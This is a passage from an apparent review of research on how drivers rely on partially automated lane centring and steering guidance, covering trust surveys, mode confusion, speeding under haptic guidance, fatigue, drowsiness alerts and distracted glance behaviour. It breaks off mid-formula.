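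Evidence from other cars is mixed. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Over that month, they spent more time on other activities and looking away from the road. By contrast, Reagan and colleagues describe work by McDonnell and colleagues, who retested drivers after six weeks of using partially automated cars on open roads. Those drivers had a higher workload with the automation than without it, which would be unexpected if they had stopped supervising. Their workload with the automation had fallen since their first test drive with it, but only on a simple stretch of interstate.

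### What regular users believe

Owners who have had a system for years are a better source on settled habits, though their accounts are self-reported. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 American owners by phone and online in 2021. About a third used General Motors' Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving in certain conditions. The rest used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot, which both require hands on the wheel.

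| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Think it safe to look away for more than a few seconds, system on | 76% | 27% | 36% |
| Think the same safe with the system off | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| Have had to intervene suddenly after unexpected behaviour | 25% | 23% | 48% |
| Had a hand on the wheel the last time that happened | 53% | 77% | 76% |

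None of these systems can drive without supervision, so everyone counted in the first row trusts their system too much. The percentages in the last row are of the drivers who had needed to intervene. In the fourth row, between a quarter and a half of regular users had experienced a surprise that required them to brake, steer or accelerate. This qualifies the idea that failures teach little because few drivers experience one, although the question covered more than lost lanes.

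Experiencing failures does not appear to make drivers more wary. Autopilot users had needed to intervene about twice as often as ProPILOT users, yet they were more than three times as likely to be comfortable not watching. One possible reason is that drivers who catch a failure in time learn that they can catch failures. Another is that drivers who trust the system use it in harder places and so have to intervene more often. Among Autopilot users who were comfortable not watching, 51% were comfortable doing so on major roads with traffic lights, compared with 13% of the equivalent Super Cruise users.

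Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show which of these is right or how anyone's trust developed. The three brands also attract different buyers, with Super Cruise owners tending to be older and Autopilot owners younger. The survey excluded 256 people who never or almost never used their systems, so its results describe drivers who had taken up partial automation.

### Losing track of the mode

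A driver who relies heavily on lane centring also needs to know whether it is on, and being wrong about this is called mode confusion. Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 drivers using a partially automated car on a public highway in ordinary traffic. After a single drive, the drivers rated their trust and the system's safety higher than they had before it. They were also less engaged when the automation was on.

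Many of the drivers switched the automation off by accident while handling the controls, and some then believed it was still steering. A driver who believes this has no reason to correct a drift, and even a perfectly reliable system would not protect against that. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?*, a video study of drivers using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S, also found mode errors, along with signs of complacency and over-trust.

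Differences between brands make such mistakes easier. When a driver steers a little to the left within the lane to give a lorry more room, Super Cruise suspends lane centring until the driver has finished steering and then resumes by itself, according to Mueller and colleagues. ProPILOT Assist keeps lane centring active throughout. Autopilot switches it off, and the driver has to turn it on again. A driver who has learned to rely on either of the first two and then rents a Tesla could pass the lorry, relax their grip and find that nothing is steering. Several Autopilot users in the survey had mistaken this kind of switch-off for a penalty for inattention.

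### Spending the safety margin

Drivers can also rely on a system by taking risks they would otherwise avoid, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. In one early example, taxi drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely than drivers without them, using up some of the safety margin the brakes provided.

Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, tested whether haptic guidance has the same effect on speed. Nearly all earlier experiments had fixed the car's speed, so drivers could not speed up. In this one, 24 people drove a simulated 1.8 m wide car along 13.9 km of curved road, in a 2.2 m wide lane with cones on both sides, which left 0.2 m of space on each side. A red dot appeared whenever the car hit a cone. The experimenters asked participants to drive as they normally would while hitting as few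 cones as possible, and said nothing about speed.

Each person drove the road four times, in varying order, after about six minutes of practice each time:

- **No guidance.** The driver steered alone.
- **Continuous guidance.** A torque pulled the car towards the middle of the lane all the time, based on its predicted position and heading 0.7 seconds ahead.
- **Fading guidance.** This was the same torque up to 125 km/h. Above that, the system multiplied it by $(130-v)/5$, where $v$ is the speed in km/h, so 60% remained at 127 km/h and nothing from 130 km/h upwards.
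- **Bandwidth guidance.** The torque started only when the predicted position was more than 0.2 m off-centre, and stopped once it was back within 0.1 m.

The fading and bandwidth versions were the two proposed remedies for speeding.

| | No guidance | Continuous | Fading | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
| Time above 125 km/h | 9.8% | 23.8% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
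| Time outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Mean lateral error (m) | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Median time to line crossing (s) | 1.32 | 1.89 | 2.09 | 1.36 |
| Self-reported workload (0–100) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 |

People drove 7.6 km/h faster with continuous guidance than without it. This saved them about half a minute over the 13.1 km analysed and increased the car's kinetic energy by about 15%. Neither remedy produced a statistically significant increase in speed.

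Although the drivers went faster with guidance, they kept some of the added safety margin. They were outside the cones half as often as without guidance, and their median time to line crossing (TLC) was 0.57 seconds longer. With fading guidance, which gave the same help for almost the whole drive but kept speeds down, the gain was 0.77 seconds. These figures suggest that speeding reduced the gain in TLC by about a quarter, but this is a rough estimate because the difference in TLC between the two guided drives was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.071).

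Although lane-departure risk still fell, Melman and colleagues argue that the speeding matters because the safety margin lasts only while the guidance can handle the road. When it cannot, a faster car leaves less time to react and makes any crash worse. The course ended with a sharper bend that a car could physically take at no more than about 125 km/h. The two largest lane errors in that bend, 1.4 m and 0.6 m, both came from people driving with continuous guidance, one of whom entered it at 135 km/h. These two cases are only an illustration, and the four conditions did not differ significantly in the bend.

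Eighteen of the 24 drivers drove faster with continuous guidance than with fading guidance, although most never felt the guidance fade during the measured drive because 14 stayed below 125 km/h throughout. They had felt the torque disappear during practice, when the experimenters had everyone exceed 130 km/h at least once, and that seems to have been enough. This suggests that people adapt to what they expect a system to do at the limits of its abilities, as well as to the help they are getting at the moment. A few minutes of deliberate practice gave drivers this expectation, which uneventful driving does not.

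Fading guidance withdraws help from the drivers who are going fastest. Melman and colleagues question whether that would be acceptable in real traffic, but point out that lane-keeping systems on sale already stop working above certain speeds and in sharp bends. Bandwidth guidance, which resembles the lane-keeping assistance in production cars, avoids this problem. It was inactive for 84% of the driving time, and drivers mostly had to steer for themselves. But they followed the middle of the lane no better than without help, and their workload was not significantly lower.

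Steering torque would not have revealed this reliance. The drivers' average torque was 0.75 N·m without guidance and 0.76 N·m with continuous guidance. In the lane-change experiment described earlier, where speed was a constant 50 km/h, guidance had cut torque sharply. Faster driving takes more steering effort, and in the unguided drives, drivers' speed and torque were closely correlated (0.92). The extra speed probably cancelled out the effort the guidance saved.

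Whether drivers would speed up like this on real roads is less certain. The simulator had no traffic and no danger, and the cones and red dots made the benefit of the guidance unusually obvious. An earlier simulator study by Mars and colleagues, without the cones and dots, found no significant difference in speed between 12 people with guidance and 12 without, but comparing separate groups is a weak test because people's normal speeds vary so much. Melman and colleagues think the increase in speed could be larger in the long run, because their drivers had only about 13 minutes with each version and trust in driver assistance can keep growing for weeks or months.

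## Reliance when the driver is tired

Fatigue can lead a driver to rely more on automation within a single trip. In a simulator study by Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012), *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, drivers could choose to switch on full automation. Those who were already fatigued were more likely to do so, and having it did not relieve their fatigue. If the same holds on real roads, many people using lane centring will be too tired to supervise it well.

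Tired drivers may be safer with steering assistance than without it, because they make more errors for the system to correct. But supervising the system is duller than steering, and a driver with little to do can become drowsier.

### Three kinds of fatigue

Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish three kinds of fatigue that reduce vigilance. Sleep-related fatigue comes from too little sleep, or from driving at an hour when the body is normally asleep. Desmond and Hancock (2001) introduced the terms active and passive fatigue for fatigue caused by the task itself. Active fatigue follows long periods of constant adjustment, such as steering and braking on a busy motorway. Passive fatigue follows long periods of monitoring with few or no control movements, so a driver who slept for eight hours can still develop it by mid-morning.

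Long driving can produce either kind of task-related fatigue, depending on the road, and it worsens the effects of lost sleep. *Observer Rated Sleepiness and Real Road Driving* reports on people who drove on real roads before lunch, after lunch and at night. Their sleepiness ratings, blink durations and SDLP were all higher at night and rose with time spent driving, and the effect of driving time depended on the time of day.

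Sleep-related fatigue impairs steering most obviously, because a driver who nods off stops steering. Rimini-Doering, Altmueller and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Lane Departure Warning on Drowsy Drivers' Performance and State*, had young men drive a featureless simulated road for about two and a half hours. In 53 usable drives they identified several hundred microsleeps (episodes of sleep lasting a few seconds). A car drifting at 0.2 m/s, as in the earlier example, covers 0.8 m of the 0.85 m between it and the line during a four-second microsleep.

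Fatigue from driving itself can be harder to see. *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Matthews and Desmond in which fatigued drivers made fewer small steering movements on straight roads. Their heading errors also grew on straight roads, but not in bends, where driving was harder. Matthews and Desmond suggested that drivers underestimated how much effort the easy stretches needed.

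The missing small corrections matter because a larger heading error takes the car to the line sooner. At 100 km/h, an error of 0.2 degrees moves the car sideways at about 0.1 m/s, so a centred car takes almost nine seconds to reach the line. If the driver lets the error grow to 0.5 degrees, the car covers the same distance in 3.5 seconds.

Passive fatigue may not affect lane position until an emergency occurs. In the second of two experiments by Saxby and colleagues, passive fatigue slowed drivers' braking and steering in an emergency and made a crash more likely, but did not change a measure of vehicle control.

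### Steering guidance for fatigued drivers

In *The Effect of a Haptic Guidance Steering System on Fatigue-Related Driver Behavior* (2017), Wang, Zheng, Kaizuka, Shimono and Nakano tested haptic guidance on fatigued drivers in a simulator. Fatigue reduced the drivers' visual attention, which made them follow the lane less well, and guidance made up for the decline in lane following. Wang's 2021 doctoral thesis on the group's experiments, *Analysis and Modeling of Driver Behavior with Integrated Feedback*, also reports that guidance improved lane following when fatigue had reduced visual attention.

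The improvement fits the later driver model by Wang and colleagues, in which the simulated driver with the longest processing delay gained most from guidance. But like any lane-keeping result measured under assistance, the improvement is weak evidence of how alert the drivers were.

The torque affected the drivers' state, and their visual attention increased. The study therefore did not find the loss of alertness that one might fear from handing over part of the steering. One possible explanation is that the torque itself is a stimulus. A driver who feels the wheel move has a reason to look up and check why, long before the car reaches the line.

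Guidance may not keep someone awake through a night of driving, because people get used to repeated sensations and a driver may learn that the torque needs no response. Guidance also reduces physical work, as the same group's lane-change experiment showed. This helps a driver worn out by hours of gusty crosswinds, but it removes some of the little activity left for one who is drowsy because the road is empty. Saxby and colleagues similarly suggest that reducing workload in general may help only with active fatigue.

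### Automation as a cause of fatigue

Desmond and Hancock's idea of passive fatigue grew partly out of experiments with automation. In *Fatigue and Automation-Induced Impairments in Simulated Driving Performance*, Desmond, Hancock and Monette (1998) had people drive once manually and once with an automated system. They disturbed each drive once early, once midway and once late. In the automated drive, the disturbances were failures of the automation.

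Saxby and colleagues later set out to produce active and passive fatigue separately. In their first experiment, 108 students (average age about 20) each did one of three things for 10, 30 or 50 minutes:

- **Active fatigue.** They drove through simulated gusts of wind that forced them to keep correcting.
- **Passive fatigue.** They watched the car steer and control its own speed. If one of two red diamonds on the screen turned into an arrow, they had to operate the turn signal, but this never happened.
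- **Control.** They drove normally, without gusts.

The road and scenery were the same for all the students. Those who steered against the wind reported distress and overload. Those who monitored the automation reported a large loss of engagement (energy, interest and concentration) and found the task less challenging.

In the second experiment, 168 people did the same kinds of drive, each ending with an emergency in which a van pulled out. Drivers with passive fatigue were the slowest to brake and steer, while active fatigue did not measurably slow either response. Fatigue alone may not explain the passive group's delay. They had been watching while the other two groups steered, so some of the delay may have come from having to start driving again. Separating these causes matters less for a driver whose lane centring fails, since they would face both at once.

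*Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (2021) reports that drivers' performance on a detection task began to decline after 40 minutes of automated driving. Alpha activity in the brain, which tends to rise with drowsiness, changed at about the same time.

Newer work focuses on remedies, mostly for Level 3 automation. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) examines whether talking with a chatbot reduces passive fatigue. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) examines reminders that combine smells and sounds. Drivers in that study had 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving with no other task, half as long as it took for performance to fall in the 2021 study. The researchers measured sleepiness with a rating scale, but the remedies may work differently after an hour or two. *Comparative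 Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms* (2026) compares the two kinds of fatigue in only eleven men playing a commercial truck-driving game. These studies add little about lane centring, for which older experiments on sleepiness are still the better guide.

### Sleepiness while supervising

Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested 59 people in three simulator studies, reported in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*. Each person drove manually for about 48 minutes in the daytime and supervised an automated car for 48 minutes, in random order. They kept both hands on the wheel throughout and pressed a button whenever they saw a road sign on the right. In the third study they listened to music they had chosen.

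Electrodes near the eyes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which are typical of falling asleep. After each drive, people rated their sleepiness on a scale from 1 to 9 and did a five-minute reaction test. Each cell below gives the average for manual driving, then for supervising.

| | Study 1 (19 people) | Study 2 (20) | Study 3, with music (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements per drive | 5.0, 14.5 | 0.8, 6.9 | 0.8, 5.8 |
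| Sleepiness rating | 5.4, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.6 | 4.7, 5.9 |
| Reaction time (ms) | 302, 318 | 273, 294 | 263, 265 |
| Reactions slower than 500 ms | 1.0, 2.3 | 0.6, 1.7 | 0.8, 0.5 |

The eye movements and the ratings rose in all three studies. Music seems to have protected people's reactions, but not to have kept them from getting sleepy. (The reaction-time figures for the first study come from only nine people, and the difference in their averages was not statistically significant.)

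In the second study, reactions slowed by 22 ms on average, during which a car drifting at 0.2 m/s moves sideways by about 4 mm. Flynn-Evans and colleagues note that a slowing of 15 ms matches a blood alcohol level of 0.5 g/L, which makes the average slowing sound more important for lane-keeping than it is. The slow eye movements are more worrying, because someone on the verge of sleep may miss a drift entirely.

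A road experiment found a much weaker effect in the daytime. Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, compared manual driving with partial automation among 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway, both by day after a full night's sleep and at night after a long time awake. ANT Neuro, which made the equipment for recording brain activity, reports in *The eego™ sports project showcase* that each drive lasted about two hours and that the Swedish institute behind the experiment always uses cars with dual controls and professional safety drivers for this kind of work.

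Driving at night markedly raised every measure of sleepiness. Partial automation made drivers slightly sleepier still, with higher sleepiness ratings, longer blinks, smaller pupils, a slower heart rate and more of the brain activity associated with drowsiness. Most of this extra sleepiness appeared at night, and partial automation had little or no harmful effect by day.

### Why the daytime results differ

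Drive length alone can't explain the difference, because the two-hour drives produced the weaker daytime effect. Time of day alone can't explain it either, because Flynn-Evans and colleagues also tested people in the daytime.

Prior sleep is the best explanation. Flynn-Evans and colleagues studied people on their normal schedules, and wrist monitors showed that they had slept only about six hours a night over the previous two weeks. Ahlström's daytime drivers had slept fully. In the second simulator study, people who usually slept less had more slow eye movements while supervising, though not while driving manually. The first study showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant, and the music study showed none. This broadly supports the researchers' view that driving manually hides existing sleepiness and supervising reveals it, in which case supervising would reveal much less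 sleepiness in well-rested drivers.

The type of system and the setting probably matter as well. The simulator was a 32-inch television with a steering wheel, and no one could come to harm. The automated car drove itself completely, slowing for pedestrians and braking vehicles, and never needed the person to take over. On the Swedish motorway, drivers had only partial automation and were in real traffic, so they had good reason to watch the road. No experiment has varied sleep, system type and setting one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement.

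Flynn-Evans and colleagues also cite a test-track study by Kundinger and colleagues, in which drivers became sleepier over 45 minutes in a car with Level 2 automation. This result is consistent with both views, because sleepiness can also rise over a long manual drive. The increase alone does not show how much the automation contributed.

The experiments by Saxby and colleagues don't contradict the Swedish result either, because they measured disengagement rather than sleepiness. A rested driver may be wide awake by every physiological measure and still be so disengaged that they brake late.

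### Warning a drowsy driver

Some cars try to detect drowsiness and alert the driver, often with a picture of a coffee cup. Gaspar, Brown and colleagues tested such alerts in the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa, a complete car surrounded by screens in a moving dome (*Evaluating driver drowsiness countermeasures*, 2017). The 72 drivers were 21 to 32 years old and had been awake for at least 15 hours, with no caffeine since noon. Each drove for 45 minutes on two nights, starting between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. on one and between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. on the other.

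Forty-eight of the 72 drivers had a system that judged every six seconds, from their steering, whether they were drowsy. It alerted them with an icon and a chime, a vibrating seat, or both. Some drivers got a single type of alert. For others, the alert escalated over three stages while the drowsiness continued, ending in loud, repeated beeps or repeated vibration. The other 24 drivers got no alerts.

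Whenever a car crossed a line, a researcher watched video of the previous 60 seconds to judge whether the driver had been drowsy. These were the main results:

| Measure | Effect of alerts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy lane departures per minute | Fewer | 0.057 |
| Other lane departures per minute | No difference | 0.95 |
| SDLP | Lower | 0.006 |
| Sleepiness rating after the drive | No significant difference | 0.10 |

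The reduction in drowsy departures was moderate (about half a standard deviation) but narrowly missed statistical significance. Drivers with staged alerts had fewer drowsy departures than those with single alerts, mainly in the early-morning drives, when drivers were sleepiest. Whether they heard the alert, felt it or both made no detectable difference.

The comparison with the 24 drivers who had no alerts is weaker than a randomised one because those drivers came from an earlier round of data collection, although it followed the same procedure. Drowsy departures were about half as common as other departures, so even an alert that prevented all of them would have cut the total by only about a third.

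*In-vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting* (Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the benefit lasts in a longer trial. It used the same simulator for four-hour drives between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., with 72 men aged 21 to 30. Drivers could take breaks, but payments gave them a reason to keep going, as someone driving home would have. One third had lane departure warning, one third had lane departure warning plus drowsiness alerts, and one third had neither.

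The combination reduced lane departures, and drivers' eyes were closed for less of the time just before the departures that did occur. Lane departure warning alone had no significant effect on either measure. All three groups took about the same number of breaks, at about the same times.

Rimini-Doering and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from lane departure warning alone. Drivers with the warning had significantly fewer and shorter departures, and the researchers concluded that the system's timing and design could prevent almost 85% of departures caused by sleepiness. The 17 drivers with the warning received more than 800 alerts, or about one every three minutes per driver, and such frequent drifting gives a warning more chances to help. In the 2023 trial, drivers could also take a break when they felt tired, which may have left fewer departures for the warning to prevent. Only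 17 drivers used the warning in the earlier study and 24 in the 2023 trial, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

Someone who needs an alarm every three minutes should not be driving on a real road. Drivers could rely on such a warning as an alarm clock, a risk Gaspar and colleagues mention in their 2017 paper. In the later trial, the number of breaks did not change, which suggests that the alerts did not make drivers keep driving for longer, at least over one night.

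### Who gains and who loses

In ANT Neuro's account, Ahlström says it is difficult to predict what partial automation will do to the number of fatigue-related crashes. More passive fatigue would cause crashes, but lane and distance keeping may prevent them. A simple formula shows what the balance depends on:

$$\text{lane departures per hour}=r\,m\,(1-c)$$

Suppose that a driver would leave the lane $r$ times per hour without assistance, and that becoming drowsier under assistance would make this happen $m$ times as often if the system did not intervene. If the system prevents a share $c$ of those departures, the driver leaves the lane $rm(1-c)$ times per hour, so assistance reduces departures when $m(1-c)$ is less than 1. A system that prevents 90% of departures therefore reduces them overall unless the driver would drift out at least ten times as often without its intervention. For a system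 that prevents 80%, the limit is five times.

The figures below are invented. They assume that supervising the assistance adds relatively little to the tired driver's already severe drowsiness, while a rested driver on a long, dull road can lose much more alertness.

| | $r$ | $m$ | Departures per hour if $c$ = 0.9 | If $c$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired driver | 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rested driver | 0.02 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

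Tired drivers benefit greatly from either system. Rested drivers benefit slightly from the better system and are worse off with the weaker one, although the absolute numbers are tiny.

The results of Flynn-Evans and colleagues give the assumption about $m$ some support. In their first study, which had the highest rate of slow eye movements in manual driving, people made about three times as many when supervising. In the other two studies, they made seven to eight times as many. However, slow eye movements are not lane departures, and the people in all three studies were short of sleep. The Swedish results suggest that for a fully rested driver in the daytime, $m$ may be close to 1 over two hours, in which case assistance clearly benefits that driver too.

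The value of $m$ should also depend on the type of assistance. Lane-keeping assistance that acts only near the line leaves nearly all the steering to the driver, so it should cause little passive fatigue. Haptic guidance keeps the driver's hands involved, and in the 2017 study it increased visual attention. Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control leaves the driver the least to do and is the most likely to make a rested driver drowsy.

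The formula also leaves out the driver's decision to set off or carry on. A driver who would have stopped at a motel at midnight without lane centring, but drives on because the car steers itself, adds hours of driving at the worst time of night. Had the driver stopped, there would have been no lane departures in those hours, so even a very good system increases the risk.

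## Reliance when the driver is distracted

A driver distracted by a phone usually chose to look at it and can look up in under a second, whereas a tired driver cannot become alert at will. A driver who trusts the lane centring may choose to take up a task that they would have left alone while steering. An experiment that assigns every driver the same task, with and without assistance, cannot detect this.

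### Eyes, hands and mind

Distraction can take a driver's eyes off the road, hands off the wheel or mind off the driving. A driver reading a message loses sight of the near and far points on the road, so nothing prompts a correction. While the driver glances away for two seconds, the drifting car from the earlier example crosses nearly half the space beside it. Haptic guidance suits this case because a driver can feel the torque without looking.

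A driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot feel that torque. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that in hands-off partial automation, drivers' gaze also scatters more widely and they look less at the centre of the road. One likely reason is that drivers normally look where they are about to steer. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which automatic steering broke the link between looking and steering. Drivers looked further ahead while the car steered, but swerved more widely after taking over to avoid an obstacle.

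A driver doing mental arithmetic can still see the road and hold the wheel. Several experiments have found that mental load makes drivers weave slightly less, perhaps because they prioritise steering over other things. A low SDLP is therefore even weaker evidence of alertness than usual when a driver is under mental load.

Mental load does not seem to make drivers switch automation on, either. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, had 29 people drive a simulator route six times, free to use adaptive cruise control as they liked. On half of the drives they added two-digit numbers aloud. Doing the sums made no significant difference to how much they used cruise control, but heavier traffic and roadworks reduced it. In the study by Neubauer and colleagues, by contrast, fatigued drivers were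 more likely to choose automation. Cruise control doesn't steer, though, and people may treat lane centring differently.

### Steering help during a set task

Steering assistance usually helps when researchers set the distracting task. Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, had eleven people steer a simulated car along a winding road at a constant 24 km/h, with one hand on a motorised wheel. The motor acted like a light spring, pulling the wheel with at most 0.82 N·m of torque towards the angle that would bring the car back to the centreline.

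Each person drove for five minutes with guidance and five without under each of three conditions. In one, they had a normal view, and in another, the screen stayed blank except for one-second glimpses that the driver called up by pressing a key. In the last, they had a normal view but also had to press a key to show which of three loudspeakers had just played a tone. The table gives the root mean square lateral error, leaving out the stretches where drivers had to steer around obstacles.

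| | Without guidance | With guidance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal view | 0.68 m | 0.47 m | 30% |
| Blank screen with glimpses | 1.41 m | 0.83 m | 41% |
| Tone task | 0.82 m | 0.50 m | 38% |

Without guidance, the tone task increased the error by almost 20%. With guidance, the increase was only 6%, which was not statistically significant. Drivers also responded to the tones 18 milliseconds faster with guidance, a real difference but too small to matter much on the road.

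With a screen that stayed blank unless they switched on the view for one second at a time, drivers kept the view on 57% of the time without guidance and 40% with it, a 29% reduction. They therefore steered blind for about 0.75 seconds at a time without guidance and 1.5 seconds with it. With guidance, the car still stayed closer to the centreline, but drivers hit 21 of 330 obstacles that the motor could not sense, compared with 6 without guidance.

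Griffiths and Gillespie count the lower demand on the eyes as a benefit, which it is if the driver uses the spare time to check the mirrors. But the same result shows that people given steering help will choose to go longer without looking at the road, even in an experiment meant to demonstrate the advantages of the help.

Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving*, tested visual distraction on a real track. Fifteen Volvo employees drove a truck 2.5 m wide at 85 km/h in a 3.6 m lane, which left 0.55 m on each side. On one lap in each trial, they also picked out the largest of a group of circles on a dashboard tablet, repeating the task at their own pace.

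The researchers compared unassisted driving with continuous guidance and two versions of the bandwidth guidance described earlier. All three guidance systems responded to the truck's predicted position 0.6 seconds ahead. The single-bandwidth design applied a constant 1.5 N·m whenever that position was more than 0.4 m off-centre. The double-bandwidth design started at the same point but kept applying torque until the predicted position was within 0.15 m of the centre.

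The lane departure totals below are the paper's averages per driver per section of track, multiplied by fifteen drivers and three sections. The last row is the average number of correct puzzle answers per driver.

| | No assistance | Single bandwidth | Double bandwidth | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures, no puzzle | 22 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Lane departures, with puzzle | 46 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
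| SDLP, with puzzle | 0.18 m | 0.17 m | 0.16 m | 0.14 m |
| Correct puzzle answers | 93 | 90 | 95 | 95 |

All three designs cut lane departures among distracted drivers by about two thirds. Distracted drivers with assistance left the lane no more often than attentive drivers without it. One driver called doing the puzzle without assistance "scary". The designs did not significantly reduce departures among attentive drivers.

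The drivers could have used the assistance to solve more of the self-paced puzzle, but they did not. The small differences in the last row are well within chance. This is mild evidence that assistance does not always lead to more distraction. But a distracted lap took less than five minutes, and the drivers worked for the company that built the truck and had been told to put safety first. A driver alone on a motorway with messages to answer has more reason to use the added safety margin to attend to them.

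### Guidance for a wandering mind

In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021) tested steering guidance on drivers who were looking at the road but thinking hard about something else, which neither experiment above did. In a moving simulator, 18 people made the same lane changes as in the group's earlier experiment. On half of the runs they heard a number every three seconds and had to add it to the one before.

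The drivers had no guidance, guidance with fixed authority, or guidance with authority that adapted to how tightly they gripped the wheel. With adaptive authority, the motor worked at full strength when the driver's hand was completely relaxed and fell to zero at the driver's maximum grip. With fixed authority, it always worked at a quarter of full strength. The table gives the lateral error at the end of each lane change.

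| | No guidance | Fixed authority | Adaptive authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lane change, attentive | 0.43 m | 0.35 m | 0.37 m |
| First lane change, distracted | 0.43 m | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Second lane change, attentive | 0.19 m | 0.21 m | 0.17 m |
| Second lane change, distracted | 0.24 m | 0.22 m | 0.22 m |

Guidance significantly reduced the error in the first lane change but not in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers overshot more in the first, which gave the motor more to correct.

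The table is better evidence that guidance still works when the driver is distracted than that it makes up for the distraction. The mental sums did not increase the error in the first lane change, where guidance helped attentive and distracted drivers about equally. They did increase the error in the second, but guidance had no significant effect there.

The advantage of adaptive authority is also hard to interpret. Drivers typically gripped the wheel at about 7% of their maximum, so the adaptive motor must have worked at around 93% of full strength, nearly four times as strongly as the fixed one. The experiment therefore largely compared strong guidance with weak guidance.

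Distracted drivers gripped the wheel slightly less tightly with the fixed motor than with the adaptive one (6.3% of maximum, compared with 7.1%). Wang and colleagues interpret this as distracted drivers handing over more of the steering. If so, the change was very small. But an adaptive system of this kind helps most when the driver lets go, which is risky if the driver did so to type a message.

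### Looking away for longer

Research on partial automation has mostly let drivers choose their own side tasks. Llaneras, Salinger and Green (2013), in *Human Factors Issues Associated with Limited Ability Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared adaptive cruise control alone with the same system plus lane centring. They concluded that drivers with a reliable system would probably take on more side tasks, including risky ones that keep their eyes off the road for longer. Their system did not monitor the driver, as cameras now do.

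Averages can hide this behaviour. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people commuting on a busy interstate for a week in a Tesla Model S. On average, the drivers looked at the road ahead 74% of the time and at the instrument panel 13% of the time. With Autopilot on, however, their single glances were longer, as was the longest total time their eyes were off the road during a cluster of glances.

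*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* covers 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary motorway driving. Among glances down or at the centre screen that were unrelated to driving, 22% lasted more than two seconds. These glances were also the most frequent kind while Autopilot was on, and drivers did not make up for them by looking at the road for longer in between.

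In on-road data from *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022), drivers' mean glance at the touchscreen was a modest 20% longer with adaptive cruise control and lane centring than in manual driving. In bends, glances lengthened when both systems were on but not with cruise control alone, which suggests that the automatic steering was responsible.

A 20% increase in glance duration can nearly double the number of long glances. Suppose that half of a driver's glances at the screen last less than one second and 8% last more than two, with most glances short and a few much longer (a lognormal distribution). If every glance becomes 20% longer, the typical glance lasts only 0.2 seconds more, but the share lasting more than two seconds rises to about 15%.

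*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found more glances down and at the centre screen immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, and a 32% increase in the proportion of hands-free driving. Boredom would take longer to build up, so these owners had probably learned from earlier trips that they could look away. The four-week field trial described earlier showed how new users may pick up the same habit.

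In a survey reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79% of respondents said they always monitored the road when driving manually, and 62% said they did so when using partial automation.

The newest simulator work concerns more capable systems. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), 34 people used Level 3 automation with no side task. They looked longer at a tablet in the car in automated mode, whereas in manual driving they looked mainly at the road. Some of the tablet viewing may have been sensible supervision, because the tablet displayed what the automation could detect. The paper also cites a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 41% of the time under automation and 75% in manual driving. These figures are a poor guide to lane centring because Level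 3 drivers are allowed to look away.

### Why a longer glance can seem worth it

Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, explain longer glances without assuming that drivers are careless. They simulated a driver who has to keep the car on the road while searching for an item on an in-car screen. With eyes on the screen, this driver has to estimate the car's position from memory. The uncertainty of that estimate, $s$, grows with each 0.1-second step:

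$$s_{\mathrm{new}}=\sqrt{s_{\mathrm{old}}^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_t^2}$$

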